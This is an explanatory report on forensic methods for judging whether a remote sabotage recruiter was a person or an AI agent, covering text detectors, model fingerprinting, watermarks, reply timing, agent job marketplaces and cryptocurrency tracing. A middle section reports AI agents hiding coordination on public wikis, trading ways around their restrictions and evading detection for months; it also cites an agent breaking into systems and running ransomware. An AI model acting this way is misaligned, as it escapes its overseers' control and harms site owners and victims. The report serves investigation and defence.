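The reliability of a flag depends as much on the share of machine-written accounts as on the detector. If models wrote 200 of the 1,000 accounts, the same detector's flags would be right about 92% of the time. Nobody knows the true share, but it has probably risen as chatbots have spread, so an old estimate would make a new flag look less reliable than it is.

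### Which model wrote it

Police also want to know which model was involved so they can ask the right company for records. Models have unintended habits of wording, and *FDLLM* (2025) calls identifying a model by these habits fingerprinting. An analyst collects many outputs from each candidate model, counts features such as words, word pairs and punctuation, and checks which candidate's outputs the unknown text most resembles.

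Classifiers can identify which of a few known language models wrote a text with high accuracy. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which a classifier picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Counts of single words and word pairs alone gave 85.5%, and formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1%. A recruiter's chat messages rarely contain headings or bullet points, so a classifier would usually lack those clues.

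Police don't have a short list of candidates, however, and a test built for five models will name one of the five even if a sixth wrote the messages. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes asking leading models to name the author of a text, as well as a simpler method that compares how often each text uses common words. The simpler method cleanly separated the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, but the newest releases from Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax, all Chinese model families, looked like Claude or GPT models. Some of the models acting as judges also attributed texts by earlier Kimi and Qwen releases to Claude or GPT, although another judge identified those releases correctly. Perhaps the mistaken judges did not recognise the writer and chose a familiar name.

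This is a serious problem in the depot case. Suppose the handler ran on an open-weight model on a rented machine, and the analysis pointed to Claude. Police would ask Anthropic for records, Anthropic would find none, and the investigators might conclude that no AI was involved. An attribution is a reason to ask a company for records, but a failure to find any is only weak evidence that a language model didn't write the messages.

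Attribution also does not always carry over from one language to another, according to recent findings cited in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), which covers English, Chinese and Persian. A profile of a model's English may therefore be a poor guide to its Ukrainian.

The same techniques can identify people. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that identified who wrote Greek tweets by comparing short runs of letters and words. Those tweets are as short and informal as a handler's messages. If police arrest a suspected recruiter, they can compare his private messages with the depot chat. A good match would be direct evidence of a human handler, which none of the AI detectors can provide. A poor match would prove less, because a model may have drafted or translated what he sent.

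### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical signal that the company running a model adds to the text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to choose a "green" list of tokens from the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. The list changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. In one common setup, the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests this setup on texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens.

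To read the mark, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Unmarked text should contain about a quarter by chance. The test statistic is

z = (G − T/4) / √(T × 1/4 × 3/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. Suppose a mark raises the green share to 40%. In 300 tokens that means 120 green ones where chance would give 75, so z is 6, and a person's text would almost never reach that. In a 20-token message it means eight where chance would give five. Ordinary human text does that about one time in ten.

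Police cannot run this test without the key, so the company must either run it for them or hand the key over. A court might then have to trust the company's answer. *VOW* (2026) proposes tying detection to a key the company commits to in advance, so that it cannot switch keys later. Even then, a positive result shows only that the text is consistent with that key.

Watermark detection has performed poorly in tests. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that three watermarking schemes detected between 17% and 30% of the text they had marked. SynthID, Google's scheme, detected 20% and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked text, so a positive result is only about four times as likely for marked text as for unmarked. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which SynthID had found it. The paper also cites earlier work in which translation cut SynthID's detection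 rate to 23%.

The lack of a watermark is little evidence of a human handler, because many models add no mark, anyone running an open-weight model decides whether to add one, and a handler's translation program may have removed it. A clear watermark detection over a long chat would be much stronger evidence. It would also identify the company, which police could then ask which account generated the text.

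### Why machine text does not mean an AI handler

Even if a test correctly flags the depot chat as written by a model, the handler may still have been a person who told a chatbot to make each message sound friendlier. Officers of state intelligence services can also use models to draft, translate and make images.

The test does little to distinguish an AI agent from a human handler who uses a model, as some invented figures show. Before the test, police think there is a 60% chance of a human handler writing alone, 30% of a machine-assisted handler and 10% of an AI agent. The detector flags a human writing alone 2% of the time and either of the others 90% of the time. After a flag, the chance of a human writing alone falls to about 3%, while the chance of a machine-assisted handler rises to 73% and of an agent to 24%. The flag makes a human writing alone unlikely, but a machine-assisted handler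 is still three times as likely as an agent because the detector flags both at the same rate.

Checking messages one by one would not help distinguish an AI agent from a human handler who uses a model. The human probably types short messages such as "ok" and "where are you" himself and uses the model for long instructions, so a detector would flag only the long messages. An AI agent's chat would show the same pattern because detectors miss most short machine-written messages.

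### Slips in the text

A single odd message can be more useful than a score for the whole chat. The analyst has to ask how it got into the chat, because some mistakes suggest that a person copied text out of a chatbot and others suggest that a program sent it directly.

A refusal is the most obvious example. It shows that a model was involved, but it doesn't rule out a human handler. A recruiter who relies on a model to write Lithuanian may not be able to read the result and could paste in a refusal without noticing. A refusal still fits an AI agent better than a person, because a person will usually notice it.

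A leftover comment from the model, such as "Here is a more persuasive version" or an offer to shorten the text, fits a person using the model better than a model working alone, because someone asked for that version. In Cali, Colombia, a criminal judge placed a draft conviction in the case file before the trial was over. According to Blu Radio's *Corte apartó a jueza que habría redactado condena con IA*, the Supreme Court found typical AI comments in the draft, such as suggestions about text that was already written, and removed her from the case. The comments showed that she had used AI, but she was still the one deciding to convict.

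An unfilled template field, such as "Hello {name}", suggests that software filled in the messages automatically, but ordinary bulk-messaging programs make the same mistake without any language model. An error notice about a usage limit, or a fragment of code calling a tool, is stronger evidence that a program sent the message, since a person copying text by hand would rarely send an error notice. Such text could still come from a translation program that connects a human handler to the chat.

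Forgetting needs more careful interpretation. Most models keep nothing between one reply and the next, so the software sends them the conversation again each time. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) explains that services that resell access to models can cut off the older messages without warning. The model then answers as though those messages never existed. In the depot case, the handler might ask on Thursday for photographs the recruit sent on Monday, or offer the first-job price again after the recruit has done two jobs.

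People forget too, and Sasha said he was handling 100 to 150 messages a day. Two people sharing an account might also lose track between shifts. To distinguish human forgetting from a model's cut-off history, the analyst can list every time the handler referred to something earlier in the chat and measure how far back it was. A person tends to remember important things and forget details. A model with a cut-off history should reproduce even trivial details from after the cut and nothing from before it. If the handler quotes the last 30 or so messages exactly but never mentions anything older, that is a good sign that a program wrote the replies. If the handler does mention older messages, that shows little, because an agent can keep notes and current models can take in far more text than a few weeks of chat contain.

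A recruit also has a reason to invent a slip if he thinks blaming a machine will help him. Before anyone relies on a strange message, police should check that it is in the forensic copy and, if possible, in Telegram's own copy.

### How courts treat the results

In US federal courts, an expert who relies on a detector must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* concludes that evidence about who wrote a text needs validated methods, known error rates and open reporting to meet that standard. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools would fail it without independent validation, partly because courts often don't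 know what data the developer used.

An expert on the depot chat would therefore need error rates for short messages in that language, not just a company's overall figure. The expert could testify that such a score is, say, 20 times more probable if a model wrote the messages than if a person did. The test alone would not justify saying that the handler was an AI.

Prosecutors might instead offer the court a printout of the result without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has been working on a new Rule 707 for this situation. The current draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would require notice to the other side. In May the committee chose not to recommend the rule yet and planned further study. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*,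 the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

Many courts in continental Europe have no separate admissibility test of this kind. A judge can appoint an expert and then decide how much weight to give the report, so the same questions about error rates come up later in the case.

Several students have sued schools or universities over accusations of cheating with AI, some of which relied on a detector such as GPTZero or Turnitin. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a commercial list of such cases, court decisions so far have depended on whether the school followed a fair process, not on the technology.

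In Texas, federal prosecutors attached results from the AI detector Pangram to an argument that the defence had written its filings with ChatGPT. The results were mixed, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia usó un detector de IA* (2026), and a defence lawyer objected that the tool finds patterns of style and cannot establish who wrote a document. The judge sharply criticised the filings, but the case was a weak test of the detector because the defence had already disclosed in at least one motion that it used AI, as Hindustan Times' *US judge slams lawyers for filing ‘blatant AI slop’* reports.

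In 2026 Colombia's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal, citing among its reasons that a detector called Winston had found "only 7% human content" in it. *IA-prepared cassation appeal dismissed by the Court*, a note by the law firm OlarteMoure, explains that the appeal also failed to identify a proper legal error, so the detector's result only reinforced the decision. A lawyer then ran the court's own ruling through Winston, which rated it 93% AI-generated, according to Matthan's *Does it really matter if something you liked was written by AI?*. Either the court had used AI itself or the tool mistakes formal legal Spanish for machine text, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

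## Looking for automation in timing, repetition and shared identifiers

The forensic copy of the depot chat also records the time of every message to the second. Telegram's servers set these times, so a wrong clock on the recruit's phone does not affect them. The times can show that a program sent the messages. They are weaker evidence that the program was an AI agent, because simple scripts answered messages automatically long before language models existed.

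### How fast the handler replied

Before a person can answer a message, he has to read it, decide what to say and type the reply, and a long reply takes longer to type than a short one. The analyst can list every reply the handler sent, with its length and its delay, and fit a line through the points:

delay = a + b × number of words

Here a is the time the handler needs before starting to write, and b is the time each extra word adds. For someone who types 40 words a minute, b is 1.5 seconds. A language model usually produces dozens of words a second, so b would be a few hundredths of a second at most.

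If a 60-word reply arrived eight seconds after the recruit's question, nobody typed or dictated it in that time, because typing it would take 90 seconds and dictating it more than 20. But a recruiter could paste a saved answer of that length in two seconds, so the analyst should first set aside price lists and anything else that repeats. The informative replies are long, quick ones that respond to something the recruit has only just written. For example, no saved answer would fit if the recruit writes that the depot gate is locked and eight seconds later receives 60 words about other places from which he could take the photographs.

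A person using a chatbot would also struggle to reply that fast, since he has to copy the recruit's message across, wait for the draft and paste it back. A fast, specific reply therefore favours an AI agent over a person using a chatbot, and a wording test can hardly tell the two apart. This evidence is weaker if software drafts replies inside the messaging app, because the person then only has to press a button.

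Slow replies are very weak evidence of whether a handler is a person or an AI agent. A person may be busy with other recruits, and an agent may be waiting for another task to finish or be instructed to pause before answering. No published study seems to have measured reply delays in known recruiters' chats, so an expert could not yet give a court an error rate.

### Activity round the clock

A handler who answers at every hour of the day for two weeks is probably not one person. But the handler mostly writes when the recruit does, so a gap at night may only mean that the recruit was asleep. The useful evidence is how often the recruit wrote at night and how quickly the handler answered.

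Suppose the recruit sent 12 messages between one and five in the morning and got an answer within two minutes each time. If a lone handler were awake then half the time, and each message were an independent test, he would answer all 12 that quickly about once in 4,000 times (0.5^12). But if the recruit sent all 12 on the same two nights, there are only two independent tests, and a lone handler would be awake for both a quarter of the time.

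Even a convincing result doesn't rule out a team of people working shifts. A team may reply more slowly at the same hour every day, when one person takes over from another, or its spelling habits may change with the shift. Quiet weekends and public holidays also suggest employees. A chat with none of these patterns fits a program somewhat better, but a few hundred messages may be too few to show them. A regular silence of about six hours suggests one person who sleeps, and it gives police a rough idea of his time zone. Sasha, who claimed to work 18 hours a day, would leave a gap of about that length.

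A reminder that arrives exactly 24 hours after each unanswered message, or at zero seconds past the hour, suggests a timer. A script could have sent it, but so could a person, because Telegram lets any user schedule a message in advance.

Outages are one of the few timing clues specific to a language model. AI companies publish the times when their services failed. If a handler who normally answers within a minute went silent during three of one company's outages and resumed when the service did, the replies probably depended on that company's model. Police would also learn which company to approach. However, a human handler who needs the model to translate would fall silent too, and an analyst who checks the outage lists of ten companies will sometimes find a match by chance.

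### Comparing several recruits' phones

One chat shows only a small part of what the handler was doing. If police in other cities have arrested people who dealt with the same permanent account number, investigators can put all the chats on one timeline.

Suppose there are four such phones, and in one ten-minute stretch the account sent them 1,400 words of fresh text, with nothing pasted twice. At 40 words a minute that is 35 minutes of typing, so either at least four people were writing or a program was. Several people can log in to one Telegram account, so a team remains possible. But the police have only the phones of recruits they caught, and the handler may have been writing to many others at the same time. Each extra conversation would mean more typing, which makes a team more expensive and less likely.

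Identical sentences on different recruits' phones suggest that someone pasted them or that a script sent them. A language model working from one set of instructions is more likely to give each recruit the same facts in the same order but in different words. A person typing the same instructions to four recruits would also vary the wording, but couldn't type all four messages within a minute.

Similar jobs are weak evidence of a link between two recruits, because recruiters generally start with a small task and pay after a video. Rare details are better evidence, such as the same misspelt street name, the same wrong door code or the same picture file, which an analyst can recognise by its hash. But even rare details can match by chance when police search many phones. Comparing the phones of all 33 people whose convictions in Ukraine involved recruitment through Telegram would mean checking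 528 pairs. If a detail matched by chance in one pair out of 1,000, police should expect about one false match for every two such searches.

A shared account number or wallet address is much less likely to be a coincidence, but it isn't evidence that the operation used AI. Jan Pol's thousands of advertisements gave the same contact, and the recruiter who answered was apparently a person.

### Job posts on RentAHuman

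The best public data on how automated recruitment looks from outside comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all 303 job posts visible there on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the first posts appeared, and describe the results in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*.

A customer can post a job through the website, an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools. The site gives each customer an identifier that begins with "user", "apikey" or "agent", depending on the route, and the customer can't choose it. The researchers counted 204 posts from the website, 52 from the API and 47 through MCP, so 99 of the 303 posts (32.7%) came through the API or MCP. The share of automated posts may be higher, because software can also operate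 the website.

The site has a separate label for the type of customer. It was "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 programmatic ones, so checking it would not have helped a worker recognize a programmatic post.

Since a person can also use an API, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation in the programmatic posts. The first was bursts of posting:

| | Programmatic posts | Website posts |
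|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 99 | 204 |
| Next post within 60 seconds | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| Next post within 5 minutes | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Median gap | 4 minutes | 34 minutes |

A gap of under a minute was only 2.5 times as common among programmatic posts. The comparison is rough because it pools all the customers in a channel, so two strangers who posted at about the same time produce a short gap. Programmatic posts were also unusually frequent in the first three days, which would shorten their gaps. The figures for single accounts are more convincing. One account posted 20 jobs under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor, with a median gap of 28 seconds.

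The second sign was repeated templates. The researchers compared the post titles in pairs and found 55 groups of near-duplicates. They argue that people writing each post separately would not produce such uniform titles. That is probably right, but one person copying his own old posts would also produce them.

The third sign seems the strongest. Of the 33 posts that contained outside links, 13 were programmatic, and some of these included instructions for workers to submit their results to 127.0.0.1. That address always refers to the computer using it, so a worker who opened it would reach nothing. A person writing a job for a stranger would have no reason to include it, but a program could easily copy it from its own settings. However, a human developer testing that program might have launched it without noticing the address.

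The five busiest programmatic accounts posted 49 of the 99 jobs, and each account showed at least two of the signs. Mehta and Deshkumar still write that they cannot definitively rule out a human operator behind the MCP accounts. Their examples include "Cursor Agent", which offered software work, and "Clawdia", which advertised for someone to meet a particular man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." The researchers saw only the public posts, not the software's instructions, so they could not tell whether a model wrote that post on its own initiative or because a person asked it to.

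The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. That is a small fraction of what Vot Tak's recruiters offered for arson, but most of the jobs were much milder, and 91.7% of them could be done from anywhere. A few resembled the first depot task. For example, an account called Claude offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact.

A worker arrested after such a job could hand over more than the depot recruit can. He would have the text of the task, the customer's display name, the price and any link for submitting results. The public record of the post adds the time of posting and the customer's identifier. Police could tell from the identifier at once whether the job came through a programmatic channel, and could use it to find the customer's other posts under other names. They should save the record quickly, because deleted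 posts disappear from the public list. The marketplace may have more information. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a service that programs call through an API can check who is calling and record each request.

The worker might have no payment to show, even though the marketplace handles payments through escrow. One researcher followed an Instagram page for a posted task, sent in a screenshot and never heard back. Of the 37 posts marked "completed", 35 listed no hired worker.

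### How outsiders traced OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, outside researchers linked AI agents to a company without seeing its records. The agents had left messages for each other on public websites, though they had not hired anyone.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, told Reuters that they found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. The messages were on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* counts about 18,000 posts on the site, which had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents traded answers to research questions and ways around their restrictions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two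 months, researchers say*, the agents started in May and nobody noticed for three months.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). The agents worked at superhuman speed on problems like those AI companies use to train and test models, and OpenAI employees later visited the wiki repeatedly. ICT Business reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Anyone can choose an account name or rent a computer from Azure, so neither clue would have been enough alone, but an impostor would be unlikely to produce all these clues together. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

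The wiki then gave other researchers something to search for. Within hours of the first report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent look for the odd names and phrases on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups, who mostly looked for:

- strings of text from the wiki that appeared on other sites at around the same time
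- identical or similar usernames
- work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa

In some cases researchers could also trace the activity to network addresses at Azure. They found signs of it on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, on the personal sites of two Polish tech workers and on link shorteners run by two universities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that one of the universities, Vanderbilt, had a public statistics page that recorded some of the agents' queries. On simple text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages about the Iowa question alone.

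The researchers disagreed about how many more sites the agents had used. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found messages on at least 10, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers counted at least 14, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The lists overlap, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Searching for known names and phrases also misses any agent that used different ones.

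The attribution to OpenAI is weaker for the other sites than for the wiki. Axios reports that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, because they could read the posts but could not see who was running the agents. A shared phrase links a site to the wiki, and the whole group's link to OpenAI depends on the wiki.

Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the report came out. When Reuters asked about the other sites, the company did not say how many there were. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in and was working on rules for reporting such behaviour. A few hours later, Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, received an unsigned email from OpenAI about the incident.

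By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). The company was searching about 50 petabytes of its own logs, month by month, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. Its review includes a category called "agent spam" for agents that post on other people's websites. Even with these logs, OpenAI didn't discover its agents' June visits to Australian government sites until mid-August, and it told the agencies in September.

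Website owners can search their own records too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published a list of edits by OpenAI's agents in October. It was less certain about some notes left in one of its public tools, and described the agents there as "likely operated by OpenAI" (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

### What one phone would offer

The depot recruit's phone has few of the clues that worked on the public websites:

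| Clue | OpenAI's agents | The depot recruit's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Thousands of posts that anyone could search | One private chat and one public advertisement |
| Names | Thousands, about half of them suggesting OpenAI | One username and one permanent account number |
| Unusual tasks | The same obscure statistics question on several sites | A fire that any sabotage recruiter might order |
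| Network addresses | Microsoft Azure | None, because the messages passed through Telegram's servers |
| Confirmation | OpenAI acknowledged the wiki | No company to ask |

Having no company to ask may be the hardest gap to fill. Hugging Face could examine its own computers, which gave it far better evidence than a phone would. It recognised that an AI agent had broken in but did not know whose it was until OpenAI said so five days later, according to The Record.

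The advertisement is the most promising item in the phone's column because it was public. Police can search other job chats for its wording and contact account, much as the researchers searched for phrases from the wiki. Each copy may lead to someone else who answered it. Some of those people will have refused the job and may agree to show their chats. With five or six chats, police could test whether the handler was writing to several people at once.

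This method works best for a handler who recruits in bulk. An unsanctioned agent that needed one fire to finish some other task might have posted one advertisement and written to one man. Police would then find no matches, just as they would with a human handler who had recruited only once.

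## Tracing the payments

If a search for copies of the advertisement turns up no other recruits, police still have the three cryptocurrency payments, which a handler cannot delete. They follow the money back from the recruit's wallet to the address that paid him, then to the source of that address's funds, until they reach a company that has checked a customer's identity.

### What the ledger records

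A blockchain is a public list of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Each entry has an identifier, a time, an amount, a sender and a recipient. The sender and recipient appear only as addresses, long strings of characters that work like account numbers without names. Any person or program that holds the secret key to an address can spend the money there.

Suppose the depot recruit received 60 USDT for the photographs, then 400 before the fire and 600 after it. USDT, also called tether, is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep each unit worth one US dollar. With the identifiers from his wallet app, an analyst can look up each payment and see which address sent it. Here, each payment came from a different address.

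The analyst then has to find out whether those addresses have the same owner. Moving USDT usually costs a small fee in the network's own currency, so somebody had to put that currency into each address. If one wallet supplied the fee money for all three, the addresses probably have the same owner, even if they never sent each other any USDT.

Bitcoin allows a different test because one payment can combine money from several addresses. Someone who owes 0.010 bitcoin might pay it from one address that holds 0.006 and another that holds 0.005. The sender needs the keys to both, so analysts assume they have the same owner. The leftover 0.001, minus a fee, usually returns to the sender at another address, which analysts add to the group if they can tell it apart from the recipient's. If a later payment combines one of these addresses with a fourth, they add the fourth too.

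Assuming that addresses used to fund the same transaction belong to one person can lead to mistakes. Some wallets deliberately combine strangers' payments into one transaction, and an exchange spends money for thousands of customers from the same addresses. One wrong link can merge the entire payment histories of two unrelated people.

Blockchain-analysis firms sell software that groups addresses and attaches labels, such as the name of an exchange. An officer can check any payment on the public ledger, but often has to take the firm's word for a label, and the firm has a commercial reason to sound sure. In court, the prosecution should be able to explain how the firm arrived at each label it relies on.

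### Where an address becomes a name

Most large exchanges check a customer's identity document before letting them trade. They also give each customer a personal deposit address and then sweep the deposits into a common pool. Following the coins beyond an exchange is pointless, because coins leaving the pool can't be matched to a particular customer's deposit. Police have to send the exchange the transaction identifier and ask which account it belongs to. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required exchanges to pass on the names of payer and recipient with each transfer.

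The name an exchange gives police may be wrong. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, which sells tracing services, reports that criminals buy AI-generated identity documents to open exchange accounts, along with tools that defeat the video check. Police would then have the details of someone who does not exist or whose papers were stolen. The exchange may also have login times and network addresses, which are harder to invent.

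Many recruits and handlers avoid the large exchanges. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by a London defence think tank, describes informal desks that swap cash for cryptocurrency and ask for little or no identification. One participant in the expert workshop behind the paper counted 15 on a single street in Toronto. To map these desks, investigators have to visit each one and record its cryptocurrency address, which the owner can change with a few clicks.

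A bank transfer gives police an account holder's name immediately, but that person may only be passing the money on. RUSI's participants described payments through accounts held by lawyers and other intermediaries with respectable jobs.

The issuer of a prepaid card or gift card can use its number to find which shop activated it and when. If someone bought the card with cash, the shop's cameras may have recorded the buyer, provided that police ask for the footage before it is deleted. EU rules let issuers skip the identity check only on cards that hold up to €150, with a limit of €50 for an online payment. An AI agent cannot buy a card in person, so it would have to buy the code online, which leaves an order, the email address that received the code and another payment to trace. A cash purchase therefore shows that a person was involved, though that person could be another recruit.

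When a job platform holds payments in escrow, the ledger doesn't link the customer directly to the worker, but the platform's records provide a better trail. On RentAHuman, the marketplace holds the customer's money and releases it when the job is finished. A worker paid in cryptocurrency would see the platform's address as the sender, but the platform's accounts should connect the job, the worker, the customer's identifier and the card or wallet that funded the escrow. A card company or bank may well have a record too, since *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* reports that 278 of the 303 posts gave their price in US dollars, 12 in euros and only 13 in cryptocurrency. Worker profiles also include cryptocurrency addresses, which would let police look for other payments to the same worker outside the platform.

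### How far investigators have got

The best court record of a remotely recruited saboteur's pay is the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). Roman Lavrynovych burned a car that had belonged to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in London in May 2025, and then set fires at the doors of two houses. He had never met the handler, whom he had saved in his phone as "EL Money". He had to film the burning car to be paid, but he filmed only two seconds. When the handler sent him back the next day to film more, the car had gone, and he received nothing for that fire.

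Vibe 107.6's *Sir Keir Starmer arson trial hears Ukrainian did a bad job* reports his testimony that he was offered £3,000 in cryptocurrency for the car, that he turned it down at first, and that El Money then threatened him. The judge sentenced him to seven years and his accomplice, Stanislav Carpiuc, to two. The judge considered Carpiuc's most significant contribution to be trying to collect the money. Nobody had promised Carpiuc more than £100. The need to turn a payment into cash had brought in a second person whom police could arrest.

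Payments do not seem to have led police to either man. The Crown Prosecution Service credits early investigative work that included telephone and messaging data. Journalists later investigated the handler. Protos' *Russia offered crypto to firebomb Sir Keir Starmer’s home, report*, relaying the British press, says that the crypto address Lavrynovych gave his handler had received funds that led back to Garantex, an exchange under US sanctions. Garantex processed billions of dollars for many customers, so that link alone does not identify anyone. The Insider's *“Young Russian diplomat” behind the 2025 arson attacks* says that the BBC and the Financial Times identified the handler as a young Russian diplomat, but prosecutors never named him. The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation* reports that the Financial Times investigation relied on Telegram archives and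 interviews with officials as well as wallets.

Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian, was easier to link to the FSB because its officers had recruited him in person in occupied Donetsk. They assigned him a handler he knew only as "Slon", Russian for elephant. In May 2024 he wrote to Slon from Copenhagen to ask for bitcoin and complained that Denmark had no bitcoin machines, according to a Reuters report based on court documents and republished by AML Intelligence. He received about $600 and had to travel to Poland to cash it. *Crypto clues in the teen spy case beyond the Reuters story*, by the tracing firm Global Ledger, follows the payment back to a mining pool, a group of thousands of people who share the new bitcoin their computers earn. Nobody could tell from bitcoin's ledger who in the pool had supplied the $600.

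A workshop participant who works in the tracing industry described to RUSI the case closest to the depot payments. Three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in USDT from one wallet. Analysts traced the money to what was probably a broker in Ukraine who sells cryptocurrency for cash. The participant attributed the operation to the GRU. The handlers in this case and in Pavan's did not use mixers, which are services that jumble many people's coins to hide where they came from. They relied on brokers and pools, which worked well enough.

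RUSI's participants put typical payments at between a few hundred and a few thousand euros, with installing a camera paying about $400. Some recruits get something else or nothing. The teenager who burned an IKEA store in Vilnius was promised €10,000 but received a used car. A car is a good lead because it has a registration history and somebody has to hand it over. Russian authorities make similar claims about Ukraine's recruits. Censor.NET's *In St Petersburg, Ukrainian national has been sentenced to 15 years* relays a Russian court's account of a saboteur paid in cryptocurrency, from whom the court confiscated more than 387,000 roubles. That account has no independent confirmation.

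Police should also check any sum that appears only in a chat. The Insider's report on Vot Tak's investigation shows a recruiter telling his correspondent to say he had burned a tank and earned $2,000 to $2,500. If someone had posted that conversation as an advertisement, it would have looked like proof of payment.

### Where an AI's money comes from

An AI agent has no legal identity, so it cannot open a bank account in its own name. It needs money that belongs to someone else, or a wallet, which requires no name at all. The table lists the possibilities:

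| Source of the money | Trace it leaves | Whom police can find |
|---|---|---|
| A person's card or bank account | Statements in that person's name, and records at every company paid | The account holder, who may not have noticed the payments |
| A wallet that someone filled for it | The transfer that first put money in | Whoever made the transfer, if it came from an exchange |
| Earnings | Payments from customers, and a payout account if a platform was involved | The customers, and whoever registered the payout account |
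| Theft | Transfers out of the victims' wallets, and disputed card charges | The victims, who can say when the theft began |

An agent using someone's card would normally have to buy cryptocurrency or a gift card, or go through a payment platform, to get money to a stranger. The company that handled the transaction would have a record of it. If the cardholder knew nothing about the charge, he may have disputed it before police had heard of him. A dispute would be useful evidence of an unsanctioned agent, though a cardholder would also dispute a charge made by a human thief.

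Earning or stealing money seems to be harder for an agent than spending it. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an AI agent that broke into a network and encrypted its files for ransom with nobody directing the technical steps. TRM Labs points out that the victim had no reliable way to pay. One failure doesn't show that agents cannot collect money, and an agent that earned money honestly would attract less attention. Still, in the first case of an AI handler, the money would probably come from a person, whether or not that person knew what it was for.

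Stolen money can be traced in much the same way regardless of who took it. TRM Labs' *Self-funding Extremism* describes how Task Force Rusich, a Russian paramilitary group, used malware to steal and mine cryptocurrency for several years. The firm's analysts could map the network because its members reused addresses and paid into exchange accounts that could be grouped. An AI agent that used a new address for each theft would avoid the first mistake, but it would still need somewhere to convert the coins if it wanted ordinary money. If a recruit accepts USDT, the agent doesn't need to convert the coins, and the identity check happens when the recruit cashes out.

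If the payments trace back to cash handed to a broker, that is evidence against an AI agent having raised its own money, because a person had to bring in the cash. The trail does not show whether that person then personally wrote to the recruit or gave the wallet to an agent.

### Payment systems built for agents

Several companies have built payment systems for AI agents, most of them since 2025. Records from some of these systems would be much more useful to police than records from others.

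Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, published the x402 payment protocol in 2025. It is named after 402, a code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required" but almost nobody used. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, the site responds with that code, a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in the stablecoin USDC, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and records the transfer on the ledger, and the site delivers what the agent requested.

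The buyer needs no account and gives no name. The ledger records only the two addresses, the amount and the time, but the seller may have logged the request and the network address it came from. The facilitator normally submits the transaction, so an analyst who knows the facilitator's addresses can identify these payments. A wallet that has made hundreds of purchases of a few cents each this way was almost certainly under a program's control, because no person buys web pages one at a time at that rate. If the same wallet paid a recruit, police would have good evidence that software had access to the money, although the wallet's owner could have made that one transfer by hand.

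Card-based systems keep more information about each payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own substitute card number, so the bank can tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed "mandates", which record what the user authorised, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 before Friday. A mandate could show whether an agent followed its orders or exceeded them, which almost no other evidence in such a case can do. If the mandate covers office supplies and the agent paid for photographs of a depot, the payment was outside its orders.

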